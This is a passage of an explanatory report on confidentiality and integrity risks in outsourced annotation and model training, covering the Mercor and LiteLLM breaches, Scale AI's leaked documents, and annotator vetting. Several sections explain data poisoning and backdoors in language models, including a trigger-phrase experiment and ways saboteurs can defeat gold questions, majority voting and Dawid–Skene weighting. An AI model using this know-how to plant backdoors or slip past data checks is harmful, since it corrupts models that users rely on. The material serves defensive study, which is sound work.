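# Security of outsourced data annotation and multi-party model training

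## The parties and stages in training a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on very large amounts of data, some of it made by others. They pay outside firms to find doctors, lawyers and programmers who write example answers and judge the model's attempts. They also use software that other people maintain, and often run it on rented computers. A smaller developer may start from a model that someone else published.

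All these outsiders need some access to the work, which puts its confidentiality and integrity at risk. Confidentiality fails when someone reads what they should not, such as an unreleased model's answers or a contractor's identity documents. Integrity fails when someone changes data or a model without permission. Researchers were slow to study these risks among suppliers. In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 59 papers on the security of language models and found that 19 concentrated on the model itself and 24 dealt only with ChatGPT.

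### One example, from instructions to dataset

In a hypothetical case, a developer notices that its chatbot gives timid, useless answers to questions about medicines. Its staff write guidelines that describe a good answer as one that names any drug interactions, asks what else the person takes and explains when to see a doctor, and that treat a flat refusal as a fault. They send the guidelines, along with some bad answers from an unreleased model, to an annotation vendor, a firm that recruits people to write, label, rank or grade training data. A competitor who obtained this package would learn what the next model is bad at and how its developer plans to fix it, even before anyone had written a training example.

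The vendor assigns the job to a pharmacist on its roster, who will work as an annotator. Annotators are usually contractors of the vendor with no direct tie to the developer. She makes up a question ("Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"), writes the answer she would want the chatbot to give, and lists a dozen criteria that any good answer must meet. A reviewer at the vendor corrects a detail and passes the example on.

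Real projects run much like this. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, tells the story of Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost work to ChatGPT and signed on with the vendor Mercor. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. Each task took hours, and the results went to further reviewers. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client".

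In the invented case, the vendor delivers a batch of 2,000 such examples. The developer's engineers remove duplicates and merge the batch with material from other suppliers. They keep the batch number but drop the pharmacist's name, which leaves a gap in the data's provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it along the way. If her answer later turns out to be dangerous, the engineers can trace it only as far as the vendor.

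### The four stages of training

The developer finishes pretraining before the pharmacist's example arrives. In this stage the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next word better. The outside suppliers are whoever put the text on the web and whoever collected it into datasets. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that most of this text lacks clear provenance and that there is too much of it to inspect in practice.

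The pharmacist's work is used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The training program gives the model her question and adjusts the weights to make her answer more probable. SFT datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so each example has more influence on the model. Annotation vendors write many of the examples, and other AI models generate some.

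The next stage is preference training. The model writes two answers to the ibuprofen question, and a second annotator marks the better one. Many such labelled pairs make up the preference data. The developer can use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then use an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train the chatbot to score highly. Or it can skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called DPO (direct preference optimisation). Vendors again supply many of the labels. Users may supply some too, because developers can train on their conversations and ratings.

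The last stage is reinforcement learning in task environments. A task environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader. In this case, it might be a mock pharmacy with patient files and a stock system, where the model has to process a repeat prescription. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Programming suited this method early because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertising copy have no such test, so developers pay professionals to write one, and the pharmacist's dozen criteria can serve as part of the grader.

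Building these environments has become a business. The vendor Surge AI published a set of 50 simulated tax jobs containing 1,789 files in *DAYJOB* (2026). The set is for testing models, but a training environment has the same parts. Demand for them is large. According to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the stages after pretraining now need nearly as much computing power as pretraining, and just as much at the top teams.

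Before release, the developer may give the finished model to outside testers, who look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. After release, a user with high blood pressure might ask about ibuprofen and get an answer influenced slightly by training data from a pharmacist whose name the developer did not keep.

### The vendor market in late 2026

Mercor has published more about itself than most vendors. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023, and in November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its October 2025 valuation. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June.

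The size of Mercor's workforce depends on who is counted. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, co-founder Foody (2026) put the company's network at "more than five million experts". Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, and told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document that shows revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, of which roughly two thirds goes to contractors. That would be about $80 each for six months if divided among five million people, compared with more than $13,000 each among 30,000, so most of the five million have presumably done little or no paid work.

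Several rivals are of similar standing. Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), and it claims a pool of over 700,000 people with degrees. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. In little more than a year, Handshake, a student job site with about 30 million users, built an AI training business with about $1 billion in yearly revenue, though 60 to 70% of that goes to the experts. Snorkel AI, which sells both data and environments, raised money in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, 2026). China has its own suppliers, including UniPat, which is less than a year old and was reportedly in talks that would value it at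 $2.5 billion.

Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* divides these firms into those that recruit specialists, among them Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1, and older labelling businesses such as Labelbox and the core of Scale AI. The distinction is becoming less clear as buyers move from labels to whole tasks with graders. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications for AI agents to practise on.

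The overlap between customers matters more for security than the size of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are competitors, but all three buy from Mercor, which earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of general-purpose models. Meta stopped buying after hackers broke into Mercor in March, and had not resumed by July. Developers in different countries also share vendors. Forbes put the spending of the six largest Chinese AI labs with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

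A vendor may therefore hold the guidelines of several competing clients, and a pharmacist may write for two of them in the same month without learning either client's name. Vendors consider some of this overlap a strength. Foody wrote of serving both AI labs and ordinary companies that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

### What each party can read and change

Hu and colleagues traced the chain from data providers and labellers through software libraries and model hubs (sites where people publish models for others to download) to the finished application. The table builds on that chain and adds the companies that rent out computers or run training for others. "Can" here refers to what a party is technically able to do, though a contract may forbid much of it.

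| Party | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation vendor | The developer's guidelines and prompts; any model answers sent for rating; its annotators' work and personal records | Any example, label or checklist before delivery; who does the work and who checks it |
| Annotator | The guidelines and tasks of their own project | Their own examples, ratings and criteria |
| Data or environment supplier | The developer's order, and so the skills it wants to train; the model's attempts, if the supplier hosts the environment | The contents of the dataset; the tasks and the grader, and so what earns a high score |
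| Cloud or fine-tuning provider | Potentially all data, code and weights on its machines | The same data, code and weights; a fine-tuning provider also runs the training and hands back the result |
| Model hub | Every file that users upload, including private ones; who downloads what | The files that it serves to downloaders |
| Software maintainer | Normally nothing; through a malicious release, whatever the program can reach on the developer's machines | Normally only the code; through a malicious release, the data, the training process or the weights |
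| Outside tester | The model's answers, sometimes before release; in some arrangements its weights | The test results on which a release decision may rest, but normally not the model |

The software row differs from the others because the maintainer of a popular library has no contract with the developer and may not know the developer exists. Model hubs scan uploads for malicious files, but Hu and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can easily get past the scans.

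### Poisoning, and how researchers measure it

An annotator has the narrowest reach in the table, but it can be enough for data poisoning, which means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Debar and colleagues contrast this with using a prompt to trick a finished chatbot. The trick affects one conversation, whereas the effect of poisoned data stays in the model for everyone who uses it.

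Some poisoning makes a model generally worse or gives it a slant on every topic, which users may notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Suppose the pharmacist writes examples in which the chatbot recommends one company's painkiller whenever the question mentions night shifts. Anyone who tests the chatbot without mentioning night shifts sees nothing wrong. Debar and colleagues list unusual phrasing, sentiment and patterns in program code as possible triggers, any of which can turn up in a user's message by chance.

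Two numbers describe such an attack. The poison fraction is the share of a dataset that the attacker controls. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wanted when a test prompt contains the trigger. An experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both and shows why a poison fraction means little unless the reader knows which dataset it refers to.

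The team fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. The researchers picked some of the refusals at random, added the trigger sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to each request, and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough for an attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. That 2% amounts to 90 examples, which is under 0.4% of the full 24,500.

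One person could also write ninety examples. At three hours each, which fits Katya's account, it would take a full-time annotator about seven weeks. That person would still have to get onto the right project and past the reviewers. The success rate above is for models straight after SFT, and preference training on clean data afterwards reduced it to almost zero.

### Careless, dishonest and hacked parties

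Suppose the pharmacist's answer gives the wrong maximum dose of ibuprofen. She may have been tired and copied the number from a children's leaflet. A drug company may have paid her to write it. Or she may have written the correct dose, and an intruder with her password changed it. The training program receives the same wrong sentence in all three cases, so the developer often cannot tell from the example alone which of them occurred. Debar and colleagues describe human annotators as prone to "both inadvertent and deliberate errors".

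Which safeguards can work depends on whether bad annotations come from carelessness or dishonesty. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered at random, and a second reviewer who works independently will catch many of them. (Carelessness can also leak secrets, as when someone pastes confidential guidelines into a public website.) A dishonest annotator chooses which examples to spoil, knows roughly what the reviewers look for, and can label everything else correctly. Checks on average quality may then miss the spoiled examples, since 90 of them hardly change the average of a large batch.

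An intruder who hacks a vendor gains whatever access the vendor had, even if the vendor screens its staff well and employs only honest people. According to the table, that is much more access than any single annotator has. Ordinary computer security helps, as do limits on what the vendor can access. The cases also overlap in practice, since an intruder often gets in because an honest employee was careless with a password.

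## How training secrets and personal data leak through annotation vendors

Suppose a pharmacist working for an annotation vendor writes an answer about ibuprofen. An intruder in the vendor's systems would find that answer along with the annotation guidelines, the unreleased model's bad answers, and the pharmacist's rubric, which is her checklist of criteria for grading answers. The bad answers reveal the next product's weaknesses, and a thief who knows nothing about pharmacy could use the rubric to grade another model's answers. All of this fits in a few files, and a rival could learn most of it just by reading them.

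The vendor also keeps records on its annotators. People who work through Mercor may have submitted a tax form, uploaded a government ID and recorded a video interview with an AI system, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among them. A criminal with a person's name, Social Security number and scanned ID can apply for credit in that person's name. Some vendors also receive recordings of the developer's users, who may not know that a stranger will look at the recordings.

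### How intruders reached Mercor

The March 2026 break-in at Mercor began with software unrelated to annotation. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login credentials. LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to AI services, and programmers download it about 97 million times a month. TeamPCP used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install libraries.

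LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code that searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and database logins, then sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code could steal credentials even when nobody was using LiteLLM. The two versions stayed online for about 40 minutes.

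That was long enough for Mercor to install the software. Removing the malicious versions did not protect companies that had already installed them, because a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. The intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors.

The Next Web dates the malicious versions to 27 March, but Mercor says the access began three days earlier. Mercor's dates are probably more reliable because they come from a completed forensic investigation, although Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in the same letter, which is a description of Trivy.

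On 30 March Lapsus$, a gang known for tricking employees out of their passwords and then extorting the employer, announced that it had Mercor's data. It is unclear how the gang got it. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* reports that the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, even though the claims were made under the name Lapsus$.

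### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Mercor confirmed the incident on 31 March but did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. The gang had posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Press reports of how much data the gang claimed to have ranged from "hundreds of gigabytes", in The Record, to four terabytes. Mercor did not share its findings until 25 June, when it sent the letter and posted a public update (Mercor, 2026). The table compares the company's account with the claims of the gang and of the people who sued.

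| Question | Mercor's account | Claims by Lapsus$ and in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the intruder take? | Some data; no figure given | About four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| Whose personal data? | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts; no employees | More than 40,000 people, possibly including their Social Security numbers |
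| What about customers' secrets? | "Very limited" impact, because many customers work on their own platforms | Samples of internal messages and tickets |
| Has anyone misused the data? | No evidence of fraud with experts' data | The gang offered the data for sale |

The two accounts of how many people lost data are compatible. Mercor could fairly call 40,000 a very limited subset of five million, since it is only 0.8%. But 40,000 is more people than work on its platform in a given week.

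The amount of data taken is harder to judge. Lapsus$'s itemised claim about Mercor adds up to a little over four terabytes, nearly three quarters of it video and identity documents, and has no separate entry for customers' datasets. In August police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The Australian Federal Police estimated that the group's whole campaign had hit more than 1,000 organisations and taken at least 300 gigabytes, though investigators were still going through seized data. That minimum is less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have from Mercor alone.

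Customers' secrets could also have leaked through screenshots of contractors' computers. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that contractors allege the breach exposed such screenshots, along with interview recordings and facial biometric data. Mercor required Katya, the writer in the previous section, to install monitoring software. A screenshot taken while an annotator is working may well show the client's guidelines or an unreleased model's answer. If the allegation is right, a customer that kept all its files on its own platform could still have had some of their contents exposed through screenshots the vendor took to supervise its workers.

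In its letter and public update, Mercor discussed the data that the intruder copied but did not address whether anyone had altered the training examples on its systems. A person with database credentials can often edit records as well as read them, so a customer that received a batch from Mercor in late March would want to know whether the examples had been changed.

### Customers, courts and investors

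Within days, Meta paused all its work with Mercor. Two sources told Wired the pause was indefinite, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the intruder had reached its proprietary training data, and a spokesperson said the breach did not affect ChatGPT users, Benzinga reported. Anthropic did not comment publicly at the time.

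Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor wrote in its June update that its business with every frontier lab had grown in recent months, which is consistent with Teiss' report only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

The first contractors sued on 1 April. ComplianceHub.Wiki counted five class actions in federal courts in California and Texas by 7 April, and Bindley counted at least seven later that month. The early complaints accused Mercor of failing to protect personal data. Later ones challenged its ordinary business practices, alleging that it monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and trained AI systems on their interviews without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies the allegations and has called them speculative.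 The contractors may find it hard to have their cases heard in court because, according to ClaimsHero, Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration.

None of this visibly slowed Mercor's growth. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than for all of 2025, according to 董 in *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元*, and its valuation doubled after the breach. These figures suggest that a vendor can suffer a serious breach, lose one very large customer and still grow. They do not prove that customers were indifferent to security, because demand for expert data was rising fast and Mercor told each customer privately what it had found.

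Mercor said in its June update that its repairs included auditing the outside software it depends on, starting to replace credentials regularly, and tightening its network controls. It said it had also set up round-the-clock monitoring and hired independent researchers to test its systems by attacking them.

LiteLLM's developers also strengthened their defences after the March attack, in which the attackers had uploaded their files with a maintainer's stolen credentials. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that this hardening did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, that stole credentials and installed tools for controlling the victim's computer remotely. A valid digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, so a company that checked signatures before installing the October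 release would have had no warning. The developers withdrew the release the same day and changed how they sign new ones in November.

### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of Mercor's largest rivals, was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, some marked confidential. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises their findings.

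The documents were ordinary vendor paperwork, but they revealed a lot about clients' AI projects. At least seven were Google manuals describing problems with Bard, its chatbot at the time, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should fix them. Scale had tried to hide the client's identity but left Google's branding on some of the manuals. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound. Other documents detailed at least ten xAI projects, including "Project Xylophone", which contained 700 prompts meant to improve the chatbot's conversation on a wide range of subjects.

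Scale had been just as careless with its workers' data. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other files recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. A stranger could therefore have read that a named person was accused of cheating, though that person had no chance to respond.

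Scale said it was investigating, and it disabled public sharing for all documents on the systems it manages. This prevents new leaks through public links but doesn't retrieve copies that people had already made. Contractors described the arrangement as "incredibly janky". It probably arose because sending one link to thousands of freelancers is faster than giving each one an account and removing it when they leave.

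Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, which put integrity at risk as well as confidentiality. If the pharmacist's guidelines had been in such a file, an outsider could have changed "name any drug interactions" to "mention drug interactions only if the user asks". She and every other annotator on the project would have followed the new rule in good faith. Reviewers would not have caught the fault, because they would have been checking answers against the same altered document. A single edited sentence could affect every example the project produced afterwards, whereas an annotator who wants to poison 90 examples has to write each one. Nobody has reported such tampering at Scale. Google Docs keeps a history of changes, so the company could have looked for suspicious edits.

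### When a customer buys part of the vendor

A few weeks before the documents came to light, Meta had invested $14.3 billion for roughly half of Scale, which worked for Meta's competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to help lead Meta's effort to build superintelligence.

Google's instructions to Scale described Bard's weaknesses, and Meta, a competitor, now had a large financial interest in Scale. Passwords could not remove this risk, because Meta could have benefited without copying any files. Someone who had run Scale would know roughly which skills each customer was paying to improve and how much it was spending. A contract can forbid that person to pass on such knowledge, but it is hard to enforce if they only use the knowledge to make better guesses in a new job.

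Reuters reported that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, but neither company confirmed it. OpenAI had been phasing out its work with Scale for months, starting before Meta's investment, so it must have had other reasons at first. No public evidence shows that Meta obtained a competitor's data through Scale, and the customers who left seem to have acted on the possibility alone.

Mercor has since taken investment from a customer too. 董 reported that Nvidia trained its two latest Nemotron models partly on Mercor's data and paid the company tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter, and that several Mercor employees worked almost entirely on Nvidia's account. In November, Nvidia was one of 13 named investors in Mercor's $750 million funding round, according to Riley. The whole round bought less than 4% of Mercor at its new valuation, so the stake Nvidia gained must be far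 smaller than Meta's in Scale. Still, Nemotron competes with other developers' models, and developers that also use Mercor have reason to ask what information Nvidia's shares entitle it to.

### Users' data and what happens when a vendor closes

The developer's users have the least say in these arrangements. In Nairobi, annotators at the firm Sama labelled footage from smart glasses that Meta's customers wore in many countries. HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan news site, reported on an investigation that found the annotators had watched people in the bathroom and during intimate moments. The recordings also contained bank card details, pornography and conversations about crime.

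Ordinary computer security does little to prevent this sort of leak, because Meta's own process sent the footage to Sama and annotators have to watch a video to label it. The wearer may have accepted some terms of use, but bystanders who walk into the frame have not agreed to anything. The reports also describe harm to the annotators, who could not choose which videos they were shown.

Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on that programme, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Staff After Meta Contract Exit*. By November the firm was closing permanently, and it told creditors in a letter that it was liquidating its assets, citing lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

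When a vendor becomes insolvent, the risk to a customer's data depends first on where the data was kept. If annotators worked entirely on the customer's own platform, the customer can close their accounts, and the vendor may hold little of the data. Copies on the vendor's computers are a bigger worry. Contracts often oblige a vendor to return or delete a client's data, but in a liquidation that duty passes to a liquidator, whose main job is to raise money for creditors and who may see the computers as assets to sell. The employees who knew where the copies were may have left months earlier, and the threat of damages has little effect on a company that already cannot pay its debts.

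A company in litigation usually has to preserve anything that might be evidence, so some files that a privacy-minded client would want deleted at once may have to be kept for years. A client such as Meta can send lawyers to negotiate over its footage, but Sama's former annotators have much less leverage over their personnel records, which the firm also held.

### What stolen training data is worth

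Kannegieter argues that data stolen from vendors could save a competitor a lot of money. The Mercor data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, to more than one buyer, when the company was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. The asking price equaled about 16 hours of contractor pay, while the files might contain months of the contractors' work. Kannegieter expects the most eager buyers to be developers slightly behind the leaders, especially in China, and cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers on a massive scale.

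The argument assumes that the stolen files include a lot of finished training data, and Kannegieter concedes that outsiders do not know whether they do. The cost of making a dataset also does not determine its value to someone else. The pharmacist wrote her examples to make one chatbot less overly cautious about medicines, and a model with different faults would gain less from them. The gang may have set a low price because it hoped to sell many copies, or because it knew that the most valuable files were missing.

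No public evidence shows that any developer has trained a model on data stolen from a vendor. This is limited reassurance, because a company that had done so would keep quiet, and outsiders would struggle to recognise the stolen examples in the finished model's behaviour. A buyer of stolen data could also study the rubrics and pay its own experts to write similar material instead of training on the originals, which would be even harder to detect.

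Competitors, including Chinese developers, can also legally get much of the same material by becoming clients of the same vendors. Any of them can hire a pharmacist to write questions about ibuprofen, for example. They cannot lawfully buy another client's guidelines or the answers of its unreleased model, but these go out of date once that model is on sale and anyone can test it. If the Mercor breach did help a competitor, it probably did so within a few months, and more through documents like those Scale left open than through terabytes of data.

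## How annotators are vetted and their work checked

A vendor can keep every file secret and still deliver bad data if it hires the wrong people or misses their mistakes. Before a pharmacist who annotates medical data sees a question about ibuprofen, the vendor checks her identity and tests her knowledge. Once she starts, it includes tasks with known answers in her work, compares her labels with other people's, and has a more senior pharmacist read some of what she writes. These controls are good at catching people who are tired, unqualified or trying to get paid without doing the work, but much worse at catching someone who does nearly all the work well and spoils a few chosen examples.

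### Identity checks and qualification tests

Outlier, a platform through which Scale AI hires annotators, asks new recruits for a name, address, phone number, photo ID and tax details. Sign-up is mostly automatic, so the company can hire quickly in many countries. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth far more than one registered in India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that exploits this difference. People in richer countries lend or sell their accounts to people in poorer countries, who do the work, and the two often split the pay.

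One of the investigation's reporters posed as a resident of Spain in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, began opening an Outlier account in the resident's name. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, because platforms recognise and block commercial VPNs. The reporter broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. Under another alias, the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said the Canadian owner of an account he used paid him 50%.

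The trade in accounts clearly exists, but its size is unknown, and the people in it have reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid one seller $100 for an account that never arrived, and another contact complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

An identity check at sign-up can show that a real person opened the account, but not who uses it later. If the pharmacist rented out her account, the vendor's records would attribute a stranger's answers to a licensed pharmacist. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure who does the work. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors accounts for signs of fraud.

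In a qualification test, candidates answer questions in their field or complete a sample task before paid work begins. The test can show that whoever took it knows pharmacology, for example, but a friend may have taken it for the candidate, and a real pharmacist with bad intentions would pass easily. The vendor can also require a degree, which helps only if somebody checks it.

Former contractors say nobody vetted annotators for "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that supplied training data to Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 investigation of the programme by the business magazine Inc., which drew on internal documents and interviews. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with submissions labelled as spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and chatbot text. Many were paid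 anyway, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN. A former manager recalled that the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly right, since the documents describe what people submitted, while Scale was describing what it delivered.

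Internal memos also told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes honest experts along with spammers, and it gives those experts a reason to rent an account in someone else's name, which leaves the vendor knowing less about them. Remotasks, another Scale-owned platform, left Kenya in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Remotasks' earlier presence there is one reason so many of the people it spoke to were Kenyan.

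### Gold questions

The vendor mixes gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into an annotator's ordinary work. Suppose the job is to mark chatbot answers about medicines as safe or unsafe, and 20 of the items are gold questions. An annotator who errs at random on 20% of items has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of getting all 20 right.

Requiring a perfect score would also exclude good annotators, because someone who gets only 5% of items wrong has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing. If the vendor allows two mistakes, 92% of these good annotators pass, but so do 21% of the poor ones. More gold questions would separate the two groups better, but the vendor would have to pay for more answers it already has.

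Gold questions can miss an annotator who mislabels only items with a chosen feature, such as a mention of night shifts. If no gold question mentions night shifts, this person passes however many questions there are. If the vendor picks gold questions at random and 1% of all items mention night shifts, a set of 20 will contain no such item 82% of the time. The vendor would need about 300 gold questions for a 95% chance of including even one. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

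### Several annotators per item

The vendor can also give each item to three annotators and keep the label that most of them choose. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and always give the same wrong label, honest annotators are always right, and a computer assigns items at random. The hostile annotators win the vote when at least two of them get the same item, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

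Hostile annotators can corrupt more of the dataset if they can choose which items they label. With 10,000 items and three labels each, the project needs 30,000 labels, of which the hostile 5% supply 1,500. If they agree in advance to work in pairs on the same items, they can outvote the third annotator on 750 items, which is 7.5% of the dataset and about ten times as many as under random assignment. They can also pick the 750 items that matter most to them.

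Paying for five labels per item doesn't solve this. If items are assigned at random, it cuts the share on which hostile annotators outvote the others to about 0.1%. But if hostile annotators can choose their items, they now have 2,500 labels and need three to outvote the others on an item, so they can control 833 items, slightly more than before.

Attackers also benefit from honest mistakes. If honest annotators each err on 20% of items, two of them will disagree on 32%, and a single hostile vote decides those items. Attackers who can see the other labels before they vote could cast each of their 1,500 labels on a different disputed item and decide the labels for up to 15% of the dataset. A vendor can prevent much of this by assigning items at random and hiding other people's labels.

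Voting also relies on annotators making their mistakes independently. Three people who each err on 20% of items will produce a wrong majority on about 10%. If all three copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it errs on 20% of items, the majority will also be wrong on 20%, which is no better than using one annotator.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority vote counts a careless person's label as much as a careful one's. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability without gold questions. It describes each annotator with a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix, which shows how often they label items "safe" or "unsafe" when the items are truly safe and when they are truly unsafe.

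Nobody knows the truth at the start, so the method can begin with the majority vote as a guess and then repeat two steps. First it compares each annotator's labels with the current guess to fill in their table. Then it uses the tables to work out which label is most likely for each item, which gives a better guess. It stops when the answers settle. In the second step, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

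π(k) × P₁(y₁ | k) × P₂(y₂ | k) × P₃(y₃ | k)

where π(k) is how common label k is overall, and P₁(y₁ | k) is the probability that the first annotator would give the label they gave if k were true.

If two labels are equally common and an annotator is right with probability p on both, their vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time, 2.94 at 95%, and zero for someone who guesses. Crude sabotage achieves very little because an annotator who is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, so the method treats their "safe" as evidence of "unsafe".

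A saboteur can exploit the same weights by labeling easy items correctly until the method rates the saboteur 95% reliable. That rating carries a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two honest colleagues rated at 80%, whose combined weight is 2.77. The confusion matrix also averages over all items with the same true label, so an annotator who deliberately mislabels only items about night shifts will look reliable.

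By 2018 researchers had worked out how an attacker could corrupt the Dawid–Skene method's results if they knew its settings. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, IJCAI 2023) showed that attackers can succeed without knowing which method the platform uses to combine labels. They choose a substitute method and use it to calculate which items to label, and how, so as to overturn as many results as possible while agreeing with other workers where they can. They favour items on which the honest workers disagree.

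The experiments tested the attack on four real datasets of 462 to 8,315 items and eight ways of combining labels. The main comparison across methods added five hostile workers to the 76 to 176 normal ones, and each hostile worker labeled half the items. When the stand-in was Dawid–Skene or a simpler related method, the attack overturned an average of 26%, 41%, 11% and 55% of previously correct results on the four datasets.

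The small number of attackers makes these results look more alarming than they are. Five people were only 3 to 6% of the workforce, but because each labelled half the dataset, they supplied between 11% and 45% of all the labels. The attack did the most damage where they supplied 45%. A limit on how much one person can label would have weakened it considerably.

Chen and colleagues also gave their attackers ten gold questions each. The attackers scored higher than normal workers on two datasets (87% against 80%, and 91% against 79%) and lower on the other two (about 75% against 84%). With only ten questions, even the lower scores would be hard to tell from a mediocre honest worker's.

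### Backdoors made by changing labels alone

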